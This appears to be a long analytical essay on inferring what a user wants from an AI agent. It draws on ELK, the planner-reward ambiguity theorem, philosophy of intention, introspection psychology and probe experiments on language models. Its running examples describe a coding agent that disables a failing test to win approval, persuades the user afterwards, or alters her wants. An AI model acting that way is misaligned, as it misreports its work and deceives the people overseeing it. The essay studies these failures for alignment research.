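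Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalties that count running time as well as length, but these don't rule out the indifferent pair, because running it is no slower than running the policy. Nor do they rule out the other degenerate pairs if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the perfectly rational pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

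### How this differs from ELK

ARC assumes that the disputed fact leaves a trace in the predictor's computation. This is reasonable for a swapped diamond, because some possible observation, such as a jeweller's test, would come out differently.

Maria would behave the same in every test whether she wanted to be on time or wanted to be late and had a reversed planner, so a predictor can forecast everything she does without a variable for what she wants. This problem goes further than that of an AI with alien concepts of people, because the forecasts could be perfect and made entirely in human terms. Simplicity would have to determine what Maria wants, as well as choose between a reporter that reads the answer and one that imitates people.

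Christiano isolates the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it wide open.

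Christiano argues that an AI can match a human expert just by predicting the expert well, but to do better it has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are errors. More accurate prediction doesn't help it identify those errors, because a perfectly accurate model only gives perfect imitation. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than describing all of their behaviour. He adds that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for.

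He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Such a model works for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Maria's request is closer to driving, because the content question is about one thing she wanted on one afternoon, and only a few kinds of mistake could matter. So the theorem is less of a problem for inferring the intent behind a request than for inferring everything a person values.

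The difficulty of inferring wants from behaviour does, however, apply to the choice between intent and approval. Maria's high rating for a disabled test could mean that the green screen misled her or that she only wanted a green screen. Each explanation is a planner-reward pair, and the second treats her as perfectly rational. An AI that assumes people make no mistakes when they rate its work will therefore conclude that they want whatever they approve of.

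### Looking inside, listening, and assuming

The theorem concerns only behaviour, so one reply is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who holds a full house and calls when her opponent bets confidently. Either she wants his money and thinks she has the better hand, or she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks he has the better hand. In this situation the two wants are opposites, but they lead to the same action.

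If we could see the procedure she follows, we could distinguish explanations that her action alone doesn't. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls when it is *below* a half, she wants him to win.

This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that. For a human, someone has to establish which brain patterns represent which things, which is close to the problem ELK poses for a predictor. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further function from the brain's state to the person's preferences. Such a model would still change the problem, because two people with opposite wants and the same behaviour presumably have different brains,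 so there would be a difference to find. An AI with a detailed model of humans is in a similar position, and how much extra description it takes to point to wants depends on whether that model has a part that represents them.

Maria also can't prove what she wants just by telling the accountant that she meant to be on time, because speaking is an action and the policy already includes everything she would say. The reversed pair fits her words as easily as her lateness, because under it she systematically says the opposite of what she wants. Her statement counts as evidence only if we assume that people's reports of their wants are usually about right.

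People do assume this, and they usually agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. Human writing contains a great many examples of people applying them, so a language model trained on it could learn to apply them too. But it would be learning how people attribute wants to each other. If it answers "What did Maria want?" by predicting what a sensible observer would conclude, it is a human simulator again. This hardly matters for her due dates, because nearly every observer would be right, but it matters more where observers share a mistake.

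Developers can also write down assumptions about human error. The usual one is that people choose the better option with some random noise. In its standard form, a person prefers outcome s to outcome s′ with probability

P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))),

where G is the value of an outcome to the person and β measures how consistent their choices are. Suppose Maria puts off her summary in eleven months out of twelve. With β set to 1, an AI that uses this formula infers that putting it off is worth about 2.4 more to her than doing it, since the natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.4. More months of the same behaviour only make it surer.

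A better model of her errors gives a better answer. On Wednesday both the work and the deadline are in the future, so she halves both, counting the work as 0.3 and being on time as 0.5. She therefore blocks out Thursday in her calendar, but the next day she does something else. Modelling her errors as procrastination explains both choices with a single want, whereas modelling them as random noise means treating one choice as a slip. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and others infer particular biases such as procrastination together with the person's preferences. The approach depends on including the right bias, and a wrong model of human preferences can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

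Even with an accurate model of a person's irrationality, an AI that aims to maximise her reward gains by taking control if she is bad at getting that reward herself. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an AI that could give someone new, easily satisfied wants. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 by her present wants, while changing her is worth 8 by those wants and 500 by the new ones. If the AI gives a 1% chance that the new ones are her real wants, changing her has an expected value of 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 500, or about 12.9, so the AI does it. Defining her intent as what she wanted when she made the request prevents this, as long as the AI can't use her later behaviour to revise its view of what she wanted then.

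### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Once developers assume a particular planner, behaviour can reveal a lot about what a person wants. In the formula above, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so enough comparisons determine the value of every outcome, up to a constant added to all of them. This works only if the person sees everything that happened.

Lang and colleagues drop that requirement but suppose that the developers know exactly what the person believes after each observation. They collect these beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible sequence of states. Another value function G̃ then fits every comparison the person could make if and only if

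G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the person's beliefs for every observation, which is to say that B·G′ = 0. It must also be a sum of scores for individual states, because the person's real values are assumed to have that form.

Maria values a repair at 10 and a disabled test at 0, and a green screen makes her 90% sure of a repair, so she rates the result 9. Her rating stays at 9 if the two values change, as long as 0.9 times the change for the repair and 0.1 times the change for the disabled test add up to zero. One such change produces the tie described earlier, with 9 for each. Another lowers the repair by 2 and raises the disabled test by 18, which gives 8 and 18. An AI that knows her beliefs perfectly could therefore conclude that she would much rather have the test disabled. An AI that ignored her beliefs would have been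 safer, since it would have scored the two equally. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some value functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximising how good things look.

The paper's driver example is ambiguous in the same way. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the user's feedback determines only the average value of the two outcomes. In a second example, an assistant installs Python and then the NumPy package. A successful installation of the package prints nothing, so the user may suspect that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can prove that it did the work by printing a long log, which the user would rather not see. The second condition removes the ambiguity in this example. One change in values would leave the feedback the same, but the condition excludes it because it can't be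 written as a sum of scores for individual states.

Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators, using two settings of each example. A learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of the four cases, and a standard learner found it in none. The theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain in one of the three successful cases, and they attributed that success to luck. The simulations are tiny and the learner was given the evaluator's beliefs, so the results show that the correction can work but not that anyone could obtain such beliefs for a real person.

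In practice the assumed beliefs will be somewhat wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small they must be depends on how well the observations separate the outcomes. Suppose Maria sometimes reads the code and rates a disabled test at 0. If a green screen makes her 90% sure of a repair but the AI assumes 92%, it infers that she values a repair at about 9.8 instead of 10.

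Now suppose she never reads the code, but the agent sometimes attaches a note that raises her confidence from 90% to 91% and her rating from 9 to 9.1. In principle these two ratings determine both values. But if the AI thinks the note *lowers* her confidence to 89%, it infers that she values the repair at 8 and the disabled test at 18, so an error of two percentage points reverses the preference it infers.

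Letting the evaluator question the AI about what it did would avoid the need to model her beliefs, but Lang and colleagues point out that this brings back the ELK problem.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

Nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties of an outcome that the evaluator cares about. Each outcome has true feature strengths, each observation leads the evaluator to believe the features have certain strengths, and the evaluator gives each feature a weight. An outcome's true value is the weighted sum of its true feature strengths, and its rating is the same weighted sum using the believed strengths.

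In one of their examples, which fits a coding agent well, an evaluator who cares about vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity judges four blocks of code. One block contains a vulnerability that she doesn't notice. Her ratings reveal how she weighs the other three features, but they don't depend on how she feels about vulnerabilities, so an AI could fit every rating while assuming that she likes them.

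The ambiguity vanishes if she also rates a block whose vulnerability she does notice. If valid code is worth 5 to her and she rates this block −3, a vulnerability must be worth −8. The AI can now mark down the earlier block too, although she rated it 5 and still hasn't seen the problem. An AI that assumed she had seen it would have taken the 5 as evidence that vulnerabilities don't matter to her. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the beliefs that the observations produce. Evaluators can make mistakes, as long as the developers know about them and the evaluators get enough other cases right.

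Background assumptions can replace some of the data. In another example, a child rates stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four suitable stories are enough to work out her tastes, or three if we already know that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scary stories. This is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for, since it doesn't come from the child's own ratings.

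A similar degenerate explanation is possible here. A model with a single feature called "goodness" fits any feedback, but to use it, developers would need to know how much goodness each outcome contains, which is what they were trying to find out. The method helps only if the features and the evaluator's beliefs are easier to describe than the evaluator's values.

Developers don't have a list of anyone's features, but they can try to use a model that covers the evaluator's real one. One model covers another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other can. If the developers' model covers the evaluator's and leaves no ambiguity, any values that fit the feedback are the right ones. However, a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. A richer model is more likely to include the evaluator's real concepts, but it needs more varied feedback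 to identify the right values.

A model covers the real one if some linear function converts its features into the evaluator's features, and the conversion is correct both for what is true and for what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré have some hope that large pretrained models could meet this condition, because research has found human-interpretable concepts as linear combinations of a language model's internal activity. Their paper is theoretical, and they present the idea as a preliminary proposal.

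The proposal uses pretrained models for both the true features and the ones a person believes are there. In the vault example, the direct translator reports the first and the human simulator reports the second. Learning intent from ratings therefore requires both reporters and a reliable way to tell them apart. If the component that should report the true features reports Maria's beliefs instead, the AI will count a disabled test as a repair and conclude that it has given her what she wanted.

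## Whether there is a fact about intent to report

The theorem about planners and rewards shows that Maria's behaviour can't determine what she wanted unless we add assumptions about her mistakes. There could still be a fact about what she wanted. A diamond can be missing even if every camera shows it in place, and perhaps Maria wanted correct due dates whether or not anyone could work that out from her conduct. Some philosophers deny that there are such independent facts about what people want. If they are right, there may be no fact about her wants beyond what some well-placed person would judge, and the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator means something different.

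### What ELK leaves out

Christiano and colleagues want answers only to questions that already mean something to the person asking, and only where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They call this *narrow* elicitation. A narrow reporter may omit events that people have no way to ask about, and it may get borderline cases wrong, such as whether an object that an AI built from scratch counts as a strawberry.

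"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes postponing the question of what people want. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, their future selves can answer that question. Safety is much easier to ask about, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

Maria can't postpone her question, because the agent has to act on her request this afternoon. But her question is much smaller than the one about humanity, and it may be small and definite enough to count as narrow.

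### Seven signs that an AI knows something

Suppose a reporter answers that Maria wanted a green test screen, when the better answer is that she wanted correct due dates. This case seems to meet the main signs by which Christiano and colleagues judge that an AI knew a better answer than the one it gave. They list seven signs and treat human judgement as the final arbiter. The list isn't a formal definition, and they don't claim that knowledge requires every sign.

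| Sign | The missing diamond | What Maria wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the world | Yes | Yes, if a want is a fact about her and "want" means the same thing in every training example |
| The two answers are very different | Yes | Yes for dates against a green screen, no for small matters of taste |
| The thing has effects that people can observe and roughly understand | Yes | Yes, since she may complain or reopen the request |
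| The AI understands how people talk about it | Yes, by assumption | Yes, if the AI learned from human text |
| The AI's best output depends on it | Yes | Only if the two wants lead to different data |
| A feature of the AI's computation tracks it and lowers the loss by doing so | Yes | Only if the AI represents wants |
| That feature helps in this particular case | Yes | Only if something the AI predicts depends on what she wanted |

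The last three signs depend on the training data. An AI that only forecasts ratings at the end of the afternoon gains nothing by tracking what Maria wanted, since a green screen gets a high rating whatever she wanted. An AI that forecasts what happens over the next few months does benefit from tracking it, because a person who only wanted a clean screen for a meeting may not reopen the request when a customer complains.

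These signs also involve comparing what happened with what would have happened if the fact had been different. That is easy to imagine for a diamond, but for Maria we have to decide what else stays the same. If she had wanted something different and pursued it in her usual way, she would have shrugged at the customer's complaint. If her way of pursuing wants had also been suitably different, she would have behaved exactly as she did. So her want passes these tests only if we hold her way of pursuing wants fixed, which is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people make about each other.

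### Bob's two answers

In one of ARC's examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people don't expect a better one for such a choice.

Christiano and colleagues do insist on the right explanation in another example about Bob, where his answer "Paris" may come from a tiny machine. People ordinarily explain that answer by what Bob knows, and Christiano and colleagues think this explanation corresponds to something in his brain, even though nobody knows in detail how it works.

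So a claim about someone's mind can be definite enough for ELK if people ordinarily use it to explain what the person does and something in the person's head corresponds to it. Maria's wish for correct due dates seems definite enough, like "Paris". Her choice of one shade of blue over another for the invoice header may be more like "7", and any detailed reason a reporter gave for it would probably be made up.

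The example also applies to persuasion. After the agent's messages about 29 February, Maria might say that a green screen was all she ever needed. Explaining her words by what she wanted when she typed the request would be the same kind of mistake as explaining Bob's answer by his schooling when a device produced it.

This supports treating some wants as facts, but it assumes that a person's wants are part of the mechanism that produces what she says. Philosophers disagree about whether they are.

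### Four accounts of what a want is

| What a want is | What makes it true that Maria wanted correct dates | Whose judgement a simulator could safely predict |
|---|---|---|
| An inner state that does a certain job | A state in her that led to the request | Nobody's, except where the person happens to be right |
| Whatever best interprets her conduct | The best reading of everything she does and says | An interpreter who has all the evidence |
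| Something her own judgement partly settles | Her sincere judgement in good conditions, among other things | Maria's own, at the time of the request |
| A disposition to favour something | What she would favour in good conditions | An idealised Maria's |

*Functionalism*, the account closest to common sense and to the example of Bob, identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. Maria's wish for correct due dates is whatever state arose in her when she saw the wrong date and, together with her belief that the agent could fix it, led her to type the request. She was in that state even if she later forgets, denies or misdescribes it. The translator and the simulator therefore differ about her wish just as they differ about the diamond.

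Functionalism does require something in her to play that role. Several processes might share it, such as a habit of clearing failed tests, worry about a customer, and a half-remembered conversation with her manager. If they all lead towards correct dates, it matters little whether we count one want or three, but if they conflict, there may be only a partial answer to what she wanted.

#### Wants as the best interpretation

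Donald Davidson thought that wants and beliefs can't be separated from the practice of making sense of people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he denied that there is an "underlying mental reality" whose laws we could study apart from interpretation. He reached this view by considering a *radical interpreter*, someone who has to work out what a speaker means without already knowing the language. The interpreter has to assign meanings and beliefs together, and can begin only by assuming that the speaker is mostly reasonable and mostly right. Daniel Dennett held a related view, that to want something is to behave in a way that others can predict by treating you as a rational agent who wants it.

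This removes much of the difficulty about reversed planners. If Maria wanted late summaries and always acted against her wants, she would be almost completely irrational. A Davidsonian would reject that explanation because, on this view, interpreting people consists in finding them largely reasonable, and no further fact could make the reversed explanation true.

Other disagreements remain. Davidson's radical interpretation leads to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls the indeterminacy of interpretation, meaning that there will always be rival interpretations of a speaker's language and no objective criterion for deciding between them. Something similar could be true of wants. "She wants to be on time but procrastinates" and "she cares less about being on time than she admits" might fit Maria's missed deadline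 equally well and make her seem equally reasonable. A truthful reporter would then have to say that both readings are acceptable.

The translator and the simulator still differ on Davidson's view, but for a different reason. The simulator predicts what a labeller would conclude from a test screen and a few messages, while the best interpretation rests on everything Maria says and does, including what she would say in cases that never arise. A labeller who learned more and more about her would get closer to the truth, and at the limit there would be no further fact to get wrong. But a person with every possible camera on the diamond could still be looking at a fake. Better labels, which ARC rejects as a solution in the vault case, would therefore help more with the content question than with the diamond, although no real labeller gets near that limit.

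Davidson's starting point may not support so strong a conclusion. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes his method as asking about the nature of belief from the radical interpreter's stance, and raises questions about the force of arguments that begin there. An interpreter who sees only behaviour might be missing something. An AI with a detailed model of Maria's brain would have evidence that the radical interpreter lacks, and functionalists would expect that evidence to settle some disputes that Davidson considers empty.

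#### Wants and the authority of the person who has them

Maria doesn't usually find out what she wants by watching herself. Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, describes three features of the basic cases in which people know their own minds. Their impressions of their own mental states are *groundless*, meaning they don't rest on evidence. The impressions are also *authoritative*, so other people normally defer to them. And the states are *transparent*, so a person who is in one normally knows it.

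Maria spends more time with herself than anyone else does and so has the best evidence about herself, but that isn't how she knows that she wants the dates fixed. Wright (1998), in *Self-Knowledge*, accepts that having the best evidence explains self-knowledge of traits such as honesty, patience, courage and conceit, which a person and her colleagues learn about from the same kind of evidence. Maria may discover that she is impatient, for example, by noticing how often she interrupts people.

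Crispin Wright's own explanation is that a person's judgement helps to make it true that she has an intention. In a simplified form, his proposal begins with an equation:

If conditions C hold, then Maria intends to do X if and only if she judges that she intends to do X.

C includes things like paying attention, understanding the question and not deceiving oneself. It can't just mean "whatever makes her judgement correct", because the equation would then hold for any judgement. An equation of this form could also hold for diamonds, since an expert in good light judges that a stone is a diamond if and only if it is one. But the expert's judgement tracks a fact that would be the same without it, while Maria's judgement partly determines the fact it is about.

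The lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge* explain how to tell these cases apart. If we can know the equation only by investigation, as with diamonds, we can imagine it being false and the best judges being wrong, which means imagining facts that don't depend on anyone's judgement. If we can know the equation without investigation, the facts aren't independent of the best judgements, and Wright thinks this is true of intentions.

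If Wright is correct, a reporter that predicts Maria's sincere judgement in conditions C gives the right answer about her intention, and for the right reason. This reporter is the fairly harmless human simulator, which predicts what Maria would have said at the time of her request. The judgement of a hired rater, or of Maria after the agent's persuasive messages, does not determine her intention in this way. The agreement between intention and judgement also covers only the content question, so Maria's judgement that the due dates are now right does not make them right.

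Critics object that the account is circular, because a judgement is itself a mental state with a content. If Maria's intention depends on her judgement that she has it, we can ask what makes it true that she made that judgement, and if the answer is a further judgement, the question arises again. Wright's defenders reply that he claims only that judgements partly determine intentions, not that intentions reduce to judgements. The account survives on this reading, but the reporter then needs something else to rely on when the conditions fail, for instance because Maria is deceiving herself.

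*Intention detecting* (1994) is more useful for ELK. It compares Wright's view with a form of functionalism and argues that he confused whether we detect our intentions with whether we detect the concept of intention itself. Our judgements might help to settle what counts as an intention, while each person still detects her own particular intentions. On this reading, Maria can be right about her wish because her judgement is about a state that exists in her. A translator could report the same state from the AI's model of her. Predicting her judgement would be a good way to find that state, but it would not define success.

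#### Wants under ideal conditions

David Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He noted that this definition raises questions, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. He held that to value something is to want to want it, and that conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

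This definition suits cases where Maria doesn't yet know what she wants. If she asks for invoices that "look more professional", perhaps she values the design she would favour after seeing a good range of designs. The right answer is then a prediction of her judgement, as it is for Wright, but she may never make that judgement.

This account fits the date bug less well. With full information about the coming audit, Maria might favour leaving the program alone, but it would still be false that she wanted this when she asked for a repair. Smith (1989), from the same symposium as Lewis's essay, describes Lewis as analysing what it is for something to be a value in general. An agent that always served what its user would value under ideal conditions could override what she actually asked for.

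An idealised judge also needs better information than the real one. To predict what Maria would think if she knew about the disabled test, the reporter has to find out that the agent disabled it and express that fact in her terms, as a direct translator does. It then has to run a model of Maria on the result, as a human simulator does. A reporter of idealised judgement is therefore likely to have a longer description than one that predicts her reaction to the screen, so a preference for simplicity would tend to select the second reporter, which is the wrong one.

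ARC's plan for the distant future also takes facts from the translator and values from predictions of what people would say. A person uses ELK to learn what might happen to him over the next day, and picks the future version of himself that he would most trust to decide. That successor picks another, and so on through many steps, and the AI acts on its prediction of what the last one would like. The translator reports whether each successor is safe and is who he appears to be. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could send the process off course, but they point out that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

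Idealised judgement may not have a definite content. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) considers defining alignment by the answers people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help avoiding their biases. But it doubts that this is well defined for real people, because a person isn't a perfectly rational agent with errors added on top, and removing the errors in a different order might give a different answer. For hard cases, it suggests that an AI should recognise what it doesn't know and, where it can, wait or do nothing. Maria's agent could do the equivalent by asking her.

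### Whether there is a single answer

A reader of Christiano's 2020 essay on inaccessible information objected that a question such as "What is Alice thinking?" can be hard either because the answer takes a lot of work to find or because there is no unique answer. If nobody can tell what Alice is thinking, the reader argued, the safer conclusion is that our picture of a single hidden thought doesn't fit reality well. We should then want an AI that works out what is relevant and helpful, rather than one that reads off a hidden property of Alice.

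The objection is right about many questions. There may be no fact about whether Maria wanted the new logo two or three millimetres from the margin. But a question about intent can have some unclear cases and still have clear ones. On any reasonable account of her request, Maria wanted invoices to carry the right date and didn't want an agent to switch off the test and leave the dates wrong. ARC requires the rival answers to be very different, which limits the discussion to clear cases like this one.

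If Maria had no intent on a question, the truthful answer is that she hadn't decided. A reporter that predicts what she would say if pressed will often give a definite preference, because people who have to answer usually state one. So the translator and the simulator can also give different answers when there is no fact about her intent.

The reader also questioned whether honest answers are any simpler to produce. An AI told to answer honestly still has to choose which true things to mention, how precisely, and with what caveats, and for that it needs some idea of what the listener would find useful. Even for questions about diamonds, this weakens the claim that a direct translator needs no model of people. ARC's proposal to penalise only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative would help, because many honest replies would then be equally acceptable.

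Christiano and colleagues discuss an even less favourable case, in which the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people think that *miasma*, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten people catch flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real lies behind the pattern that people attribute to it. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should say that miasma was absent. They would never rely on such a case, however, because the concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements. Even if neuroscience found nothing in the brain that matched the word "want", a reporter could treat Maria's wish in the same way. When someone makes a request, complains and reopens a ticket, something real usually lies behind those actions, and it would be absent if Maria had been paid to act them out.

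### How well people know their own reasons

Wright's view gives special authority to Maria's judgement about what she intended, and developers rely on that authority when they ask her what she wanted. But psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they do things.

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* argues that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements, and that they explain themselves using shared ideas about what usually causes what. Such explanations are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If this is right, a person explaining her own choice resembles the human simulator in giving the answer an observer would find convincing.

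In one of their studies, passers-by in a shopping centre judged four pairs of nylon stockings. PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* explains that the pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study shows that some people were unaware of an influence, but not that most were. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers choose the pair on the right and 10 choose the one on the left. If position had no effect, about 25 would choose each. So position changed the choice of about 15 of the 40, and the other 25 may be right that it made no difference to them.

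A similar complaint applies to an experiment on electric shocks. Yvain reports in *The Limits of Introspection* that people who had taken a placebo pill tolerated shocks four times as strong as others. The experimenters had told them that the pill would cause the same symptoms as the shocks, so they could blame the pill for how they felt. A reader asked how many of them had noticed this effect, and whether those people were enough to account for the difference between the groups. Without that number, we can infer little from the result about how many people were unaware of the effect.

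In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched one of two videotaped interviews with a college instructor who spoke with a European accent. Those who saw him act warmly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him act coldly found them irritating. A friendly summary could affect someone rating an agent's work in the same way. If it makes Maria like the code more, she may sincerely attribute her high rating to the code.

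Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people can also be wrong about what they chose. In their 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, 120 people picked the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some gave reasons that applied only to the rejected face. The group later swapped jams and teas in a supermarket, and shoppers detected at most a third of the swaps. In 2012 the group secretly reversed statements in a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked.

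### What the experiments leave open about wants

Most of this evidence concerns causes. A shopper can be right that she prefers a pair of stockings but wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson quote other psychologists who hold that the results of thinking appear in consciousness but the process doesn't. For example, when someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, but you can't say how you found it. Similarly, Maria might know that she wants the dates fixed but not why this bug bothers her more than others.

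*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to how people use the stocking study. It argues that sceptics have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision for the decision process itself, and confused introspection with reasoning and memory. A shopper who doesn't know that position affected her has failed to identify a cause, which introspection was never supposed to reveal. Earlier critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of those studies, they found clear evidence that people had access to their own mental processes.

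But some of the findings concern wants and attitudes themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people agreed to repeat a learning task while receiving painful shocks. Some heard a good reason for repeating it, and others heard only that the experimenter was curious. Those with the poor reason learned faster and had weaker physical reactions, as if they had decided that the shocks didn't hurt much, but they didn't report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a steady heartbeat that they believed was their own. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but their reports of how frightened they were did not differ.

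In most of the studies of this kind that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the experiment changed people's behaviour without significantly changing what they said about their feelings or motives. Two of the studies reported the correlation between behaviour and statements, and found none. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other investigators, and the three who still had the figures all had correlations close to zero. This is a problem for any method that treats what people say about their motives as the truth. But the statements may have been accurate, since a person might really be as frightened as she says and approach a snake anyway.

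The result that matters most for Maria concerns memory. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson also describe, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, in conditions that tend to change those opinions. They then asked the participants what they had thought a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the people whose views had changed said they had always held their new view.

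This supports having Maria write down what she wants before the agent starts, since she could sincerely misremember it after a persuasive exchange. None of these experiments tested a request that someone had just put into words for their own purposes, and it seems unlikely that Maria is often wrong about what she wants while she is typing it.

Questions about why Maria gave a rating are different. If a friendly summary raised her opinion of a repair, a direct translator would report this, and she might well mark the answer wrong. The human simulator would report that she liked the code, and it would score better in training even though no one had tampered with what she could see.

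## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can look inside a language model, whereas nobody can look inside Maria to check why she gave a rating. They can also build cases in which the truth, what a person believes and what that person wants all differ. The results separately concern what a model represents, what it says when asked, and what it pursues. For example, Maria's agent might represent her wish for correct due dates, say that she wanted them, and disable the test anyway.

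*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions as it moves around a grid with a key and a door. To estimate what the agent believes about its surroundings, the study trains *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The study also collects the model's own answers about the same facts, but excludes them when measuring the gap.

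### Truth against a simulated view

An early experiment reproduced the choice between the two reporters on a small scale. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models (trained existing models a little further) to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models learned to raise the first digit of the true sum by one. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

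Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts. As in the vault, a probe could fit the training data by learning either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to output. These can differ on Bob's prompts, where probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output.

In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training,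 the best method recovered 89%.

This is good evidence that a model can still represent the truth while it says something else, and that a simple probe trained on easy cases can find it. It is weaker evidence about the human simulator, because Bob's errors follow a rule that applies directly to the question, so the model doesn't have to work out what a person would conclude from a misleading video. Probes trained on the same labels also tracked the truth in one part of the network but copied the model's output in another.

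Some methods use no labels, which seems to remove the labeller that a bad reporter would imitate. *Contrast-consistent search* makes two copies of a question, one with "yes" added and one with "no", and looks for a probe that gives the two copies confident probabilities adding up to one. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can meet this condition perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe has no error if it gives 1 to the "yes" copy and 0 to the "no" copy whenever a question mentions a banana, and the reverse otherwise.

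In one experiment, adding a sentence that gave Alice's randomly chosen opinion of a film review was enough to make unsupervised probes report her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt left out her opinion of the text in question and only showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then gave her answer on texts about companies. Two other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

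Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could do equally well by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. They also found that ordinary probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout. Their results show that consistency can't identify the truth, but not that supervised training would learn Alice's opinion.

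*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of test on more methods, including probes trained on easy labelled questions. The task was to tell correct from incorrect solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a solution chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

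They also used statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to an unsupervised method, only partly helped. Of the features in these tests, somebody's agreement most resembles Maria's approval, and it misled the methods far more than punctuation did.

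Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political claims about what ought to be the case. A good method should give such claims intermediate scores, but the methods were about as confident on them as on the maths. A probe for what Maria wanted might likewise give a confident answer about the position of a logo when she has never thought about it and has no definite preference.

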